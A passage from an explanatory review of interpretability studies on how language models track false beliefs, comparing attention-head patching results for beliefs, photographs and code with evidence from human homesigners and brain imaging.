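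Nearly the same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, the correlation between their effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. If the heads were specialised for stories about people, their effects on beliefs should not be closer to their effects on Python variables than to their effects on photographs. But only a few dozen heads had clear effects in the stories, so a handful of strong ones could produce much of these correlations.

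A further experiment gives better evidence that the heads do the same job in each task. The researchers took 22 divergence heads and calculated how their average outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added each difference to the heads' outputs during belief stories. The difference from photograph stories shifted the model towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The corresponding figures were 20.9 for belief stories and 15.6 for code. A shift of 20 logits multiplies the odds of an answer by almost 500 million, so any of these would overturn most answers.

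The photograph result is striking because the test favoured beliefs. The researchers chose the heads for their effects in belief stories and calculated the belief difference from the same stories they tested it on. The signals were less interchangeable in the other tasks. In photograph stories, the belief signal had 68% of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had 23%.

### What the shared signal means

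In the belief and photograph stories, an outdated answer is always the first place mentioned, so the divergence heads might signal "choose the first place" regardless of whether that answer is outdated. Sahin and colleagues tested this with Python programs in which the right answer was at the same position whether or not `b` was a copy. Patching the heads still changed the model's preference by about as much as when the positions differed, so position can't explain the effect in code.

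In another set of programs, only one element of the list changed, and the question was sometimes about an element that had stayed the same. The heads' outputs still tended to distinguish the copy from the original, even when both gave the same answer. The signal may therefore mean "cut off from later changes" rather than "wrong". In the food-truck story, the equivalent would be a signal that Alice missed whatever happened after she left, even if the truck never moved. But this pattern was fairly weak, and the outputs were more closely related to the element's position.

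The researchers also tested whether the signal acts as a pointer that directs the later heads to the place where the answer is. They removed the typical difference in the model's activity between false-belief and true-belief stories just before those heads. The heads then gave more weight to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model still answered 94% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 97% before. Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 93% to 64%. Redirecting the later heads can therefore be only part of how the model reaches its answer.

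Sahin and colleagues caution that they used only three story templates, and that a model might have some abstract shortcut that works on all of them. They studied only two models, and they repeated the patching but not the steering in the second, Gemma-2-27B-it. In that model too, the heads for beliefs and photographs overlapped, and the heads that fetched the answer came later. The researchers also say that failing to find heads used only for beliefs does not show that none exist.

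Their method could easily have missed such heads, because they patched only the last token. By then, the model may already have computed from the sentence about Alice driving away that she does not know about the move. Heads that do this at earlier tokens could be specific to beliefs and still pass their result to the shared divergence heads.

### Keeping track of who knows what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories with two characters whose beliefs matter, rather than one as in the food-truck story. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

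The model seems to label each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the label for beer. To answer a question about Bob and the bottle, the model uses their labels to find the label "first drink", then uses that label to find the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

Patching produced good evidence for the intermediate label. In one example, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the model's activity at the last token from the tea story into the original story in layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activity evidently represented "first drink" rather than "tea". After layer 56, the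 same patch changed the answer to "tea", so by then the activity represented the word itself.

Some stories also specified who could see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions." In those stories, the answer to a question about what Bob believed was in Carla's cup was "coffee" instead of "unknown". The model appeared to store a label for this relationship and use it later to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers are less sure exactly what the model retrieves in this step.

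These stories are a limited test of false belief because nobody in them is mistaken. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it. The researchers found only preliminary evidence that the model works the same way in another set of stories, which does include false beliefs. They also told the model that characters form beliefs only by doing something themselves or observing it, so the experiment can't show that the model had learned this from text.

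Even with that rule in the instructions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered only 43% of the questions correctly when the story specified who could see whom. The version trained to follow instructions answered 91% correctly. Some of this difference may come from following directions better rather than understanding beliefs better.

### Separating belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied mostly base models, which makes their results more relevant to learning from text. One of their examples was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They investigated what makes a model answer "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked its actual color.

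The researchers found a small part of the model's activity that controlled which colour the model gave when asked about Anna's belief. Changing that part also changed the answer about reality, with 89 to 95% of its usual effect in the main models, so the difference was not in how the model stored the colours.

A separate part of the model, active when it processed the question, selected whether the answer came from Anna's belief or from reality. The researchers copied this part's activity from a story about someone's belief about a different object of another colour into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never gave the colour from the other story. The researchers had therefore copied the instruction to use the belief, not a colour. When they removed this part from OLMo-2-7B,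 its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

The study also tested whether models can infer a belief from what someone saw. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol should think the cup is blue, although the stories didn't include a statement that people believe what they see. When the researchers switched which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases, and Mistral-7B did so just as reliably.

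This is evidence that models can learn some connection between seeing and believing from text, but the stories made that connection easy to use. They named the person Carol saw, so a model only had to give the colour that person used. The passages about Sean and his book are harder because they mention only that he was out of the room. OLMo 2 7B, which Steele and colleagues also studied, did only slightly better than chance on these passages.

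A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extended the comparison to paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. A part of the model's activity that selected the answer for one of these also worked for the others, although what the model used for paintings transferred less well. Beliefs were no more separate than the rest. In the food-truck experiment, by contrast, the signal from photographs transferred to beliefs very well. Photographs and paintings might differ because an old photograph was once accurate, as Alice's belief was, while a painting need never have been.

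### Where the three accounts agree and differ

All three studies suggest that models keep information about the story separate from the signal that selects which piece of it to use. None found a special store for beliefs. The studies describe the signal differently, partly because their stories required different things of the model.

| | Sahin and colleagues | Prakash and colleagues | Steele and colleagues |
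|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Instruction-trained | Instruction-trained | Mostly base |
| What the model has to decide | Whether to use the old or current location | Which character and object the question is about | Whether to use a belief or reality |
| Signal that selects the answer | "Outdated" or "up to date" | Labels such as "first character" | Separate signals for belief and reality |
| Signal shared with things other than beliefs? | Yes, with photographs and code | Not tested | Yes, according to the companion paper |

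The signal that Sahin and colleagues found doesn't indicate whose belief is outdated. That is enough for their stories, but not for one in which Alice misses the move and Carla sees it. The labels in the study by Prakash and colleagues could distinguish the two women, but they don't show whether either has missed something. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together. In their proposal, the divergence signal selects old or current information, and a lookback then retrieves it. Steele and colleagues similarly think their selecting signal may be part of a lookback, but haven't tested this. Both Sahin and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so researchers could look for both mechanisms in that model.

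It is less clear how much of this mechanism comes from predicting text. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether their divergence heads form while the model learns to predict text or during later training. The results from base models suggest that at least the separation of belief from reality does not depend on instruction training. *Mechanist* (2026) also reports that heads affecting answers about beliefs in the Pythia models formed as the models learned to predict text. Every Pythia model stayed at chance in the tests by Rivière and colleagues, so these heads may be enough only for easier questions.

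### Why photographs are not enough for people

The four homesigners in Nicaragua passed the false-photograph task but failed both false-belief tasks. *Taking common ground into account* found that several regions of the adult brain, including both temporoparietal junctions, were more active for false-belief stories than for false-photograph stories.

People therefore seem to need more than the ability to handle outdated information. Language models might lack whatever else people use and treat Alice's belief like another old photograph. Or models may have learned from text that people who don't see something usually don't know about it, a fact that homesigners may never have learned.

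The comparison depends partly on how similar photographs and beliefs are. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* (Arora, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) points out that an old photograph correctly shows where an ice-cream van was when someone took the picture, whereas a person with a false belief is wrong about where the van is now. A better match for a false belief is a sign that still points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall.

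Arora and colleagues describe two brain-imaging studies that used such signs. On the right side of the brain, false signs produced less activity than false beliefs and about as much as photographs. On the left, they produced more activity than photographs and about as much as false beliefs. Adults may therefore use some regions for anything that misrepresents the present and others mainly for minds. The divergence heads might resemble the more general regions. To find out, researchers would also need to test models with false signs, because photographs and copied lists do not misrepresent the present.

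Gagne and Coppola did not give the homesigners a false-sign task either, so the homesigners could have trouble with anything that is false about the present, not only with beliefs. However, most of them could work out how an object looked from another person's side of the table, a skill children usually master at about the same age as false belief.

### Missing a sense of minds, or learning a link from text

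If models treat beliefs like photographs, they should make mistakes when the two behave differently. A camera records whatever is in front of it, but a person has to notice and recognise it, and can learn about a change later from a friend. GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looked at ice cream in a transparent container would know what it was, which fits this prediction. OLMo 2 13B also seemed to confuse one character's belief with another's, which a simple "outdated" signal would not prevent.

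But a model can't answer both versions of the food-truck story correctly by treating Alice exactly like a camera. A photograph is outdated if the scene changed after someone took it, but Alice's belief is outdated only if she didn't see Bob move the truck. In another story, Alice dyes her hair, and Jennifer's belief depends on whether Alice tells her. Some part of the model has to use these facts before the divergence heads can signal that a belief is outdated, even if those heads then treat beliefs and photographs alike.

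Text could teach a model to do this. Stories often mention that someone was away, asleep or looking in the wrong direction, and then describe that person being surprised. The results with Carol and the painters suggest that base models have learned at least a simple form of the connection between missing an event and not knowing about it. For short stories that specify what a character saw or heard, this explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that models have learned nothing specific to minds. GPT-4's errors suggest that it learned the connection incompletely.

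It is less certain that homesigners lack this link, because Gagne and Coppola did not test it directly. Homesigners may have the link and fail only at the next step, working out what false belief the person who missed something will hold.

The two explanations also overlap, since connecting not seeing with not knowing is part of understanding minds. Models may have learned this connection from text without learning everything else that people use when they think about someone's beliefs. Brain imaging can't show how much the models lack, because it measures how active a brain region is, while patching measures whether a model component changes the answer. A brain region could respond strongly to a story about Alice because people also think about her plans and feelings, which they don't need in order to predict where she will go.

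A more direct test would patch the model's activity at the sentence where Alice loses sight of the truck, instead of at the end of the question. If heads there convert "unable to see" into "outdated" but have no effect in stories about photographs, they would be good candidates for implementing the link between the two that the model learned from text. Researchers could then check whether the same heads respond when Alice is asleep, distracted or misinformed, or only when the story states that she could not see.
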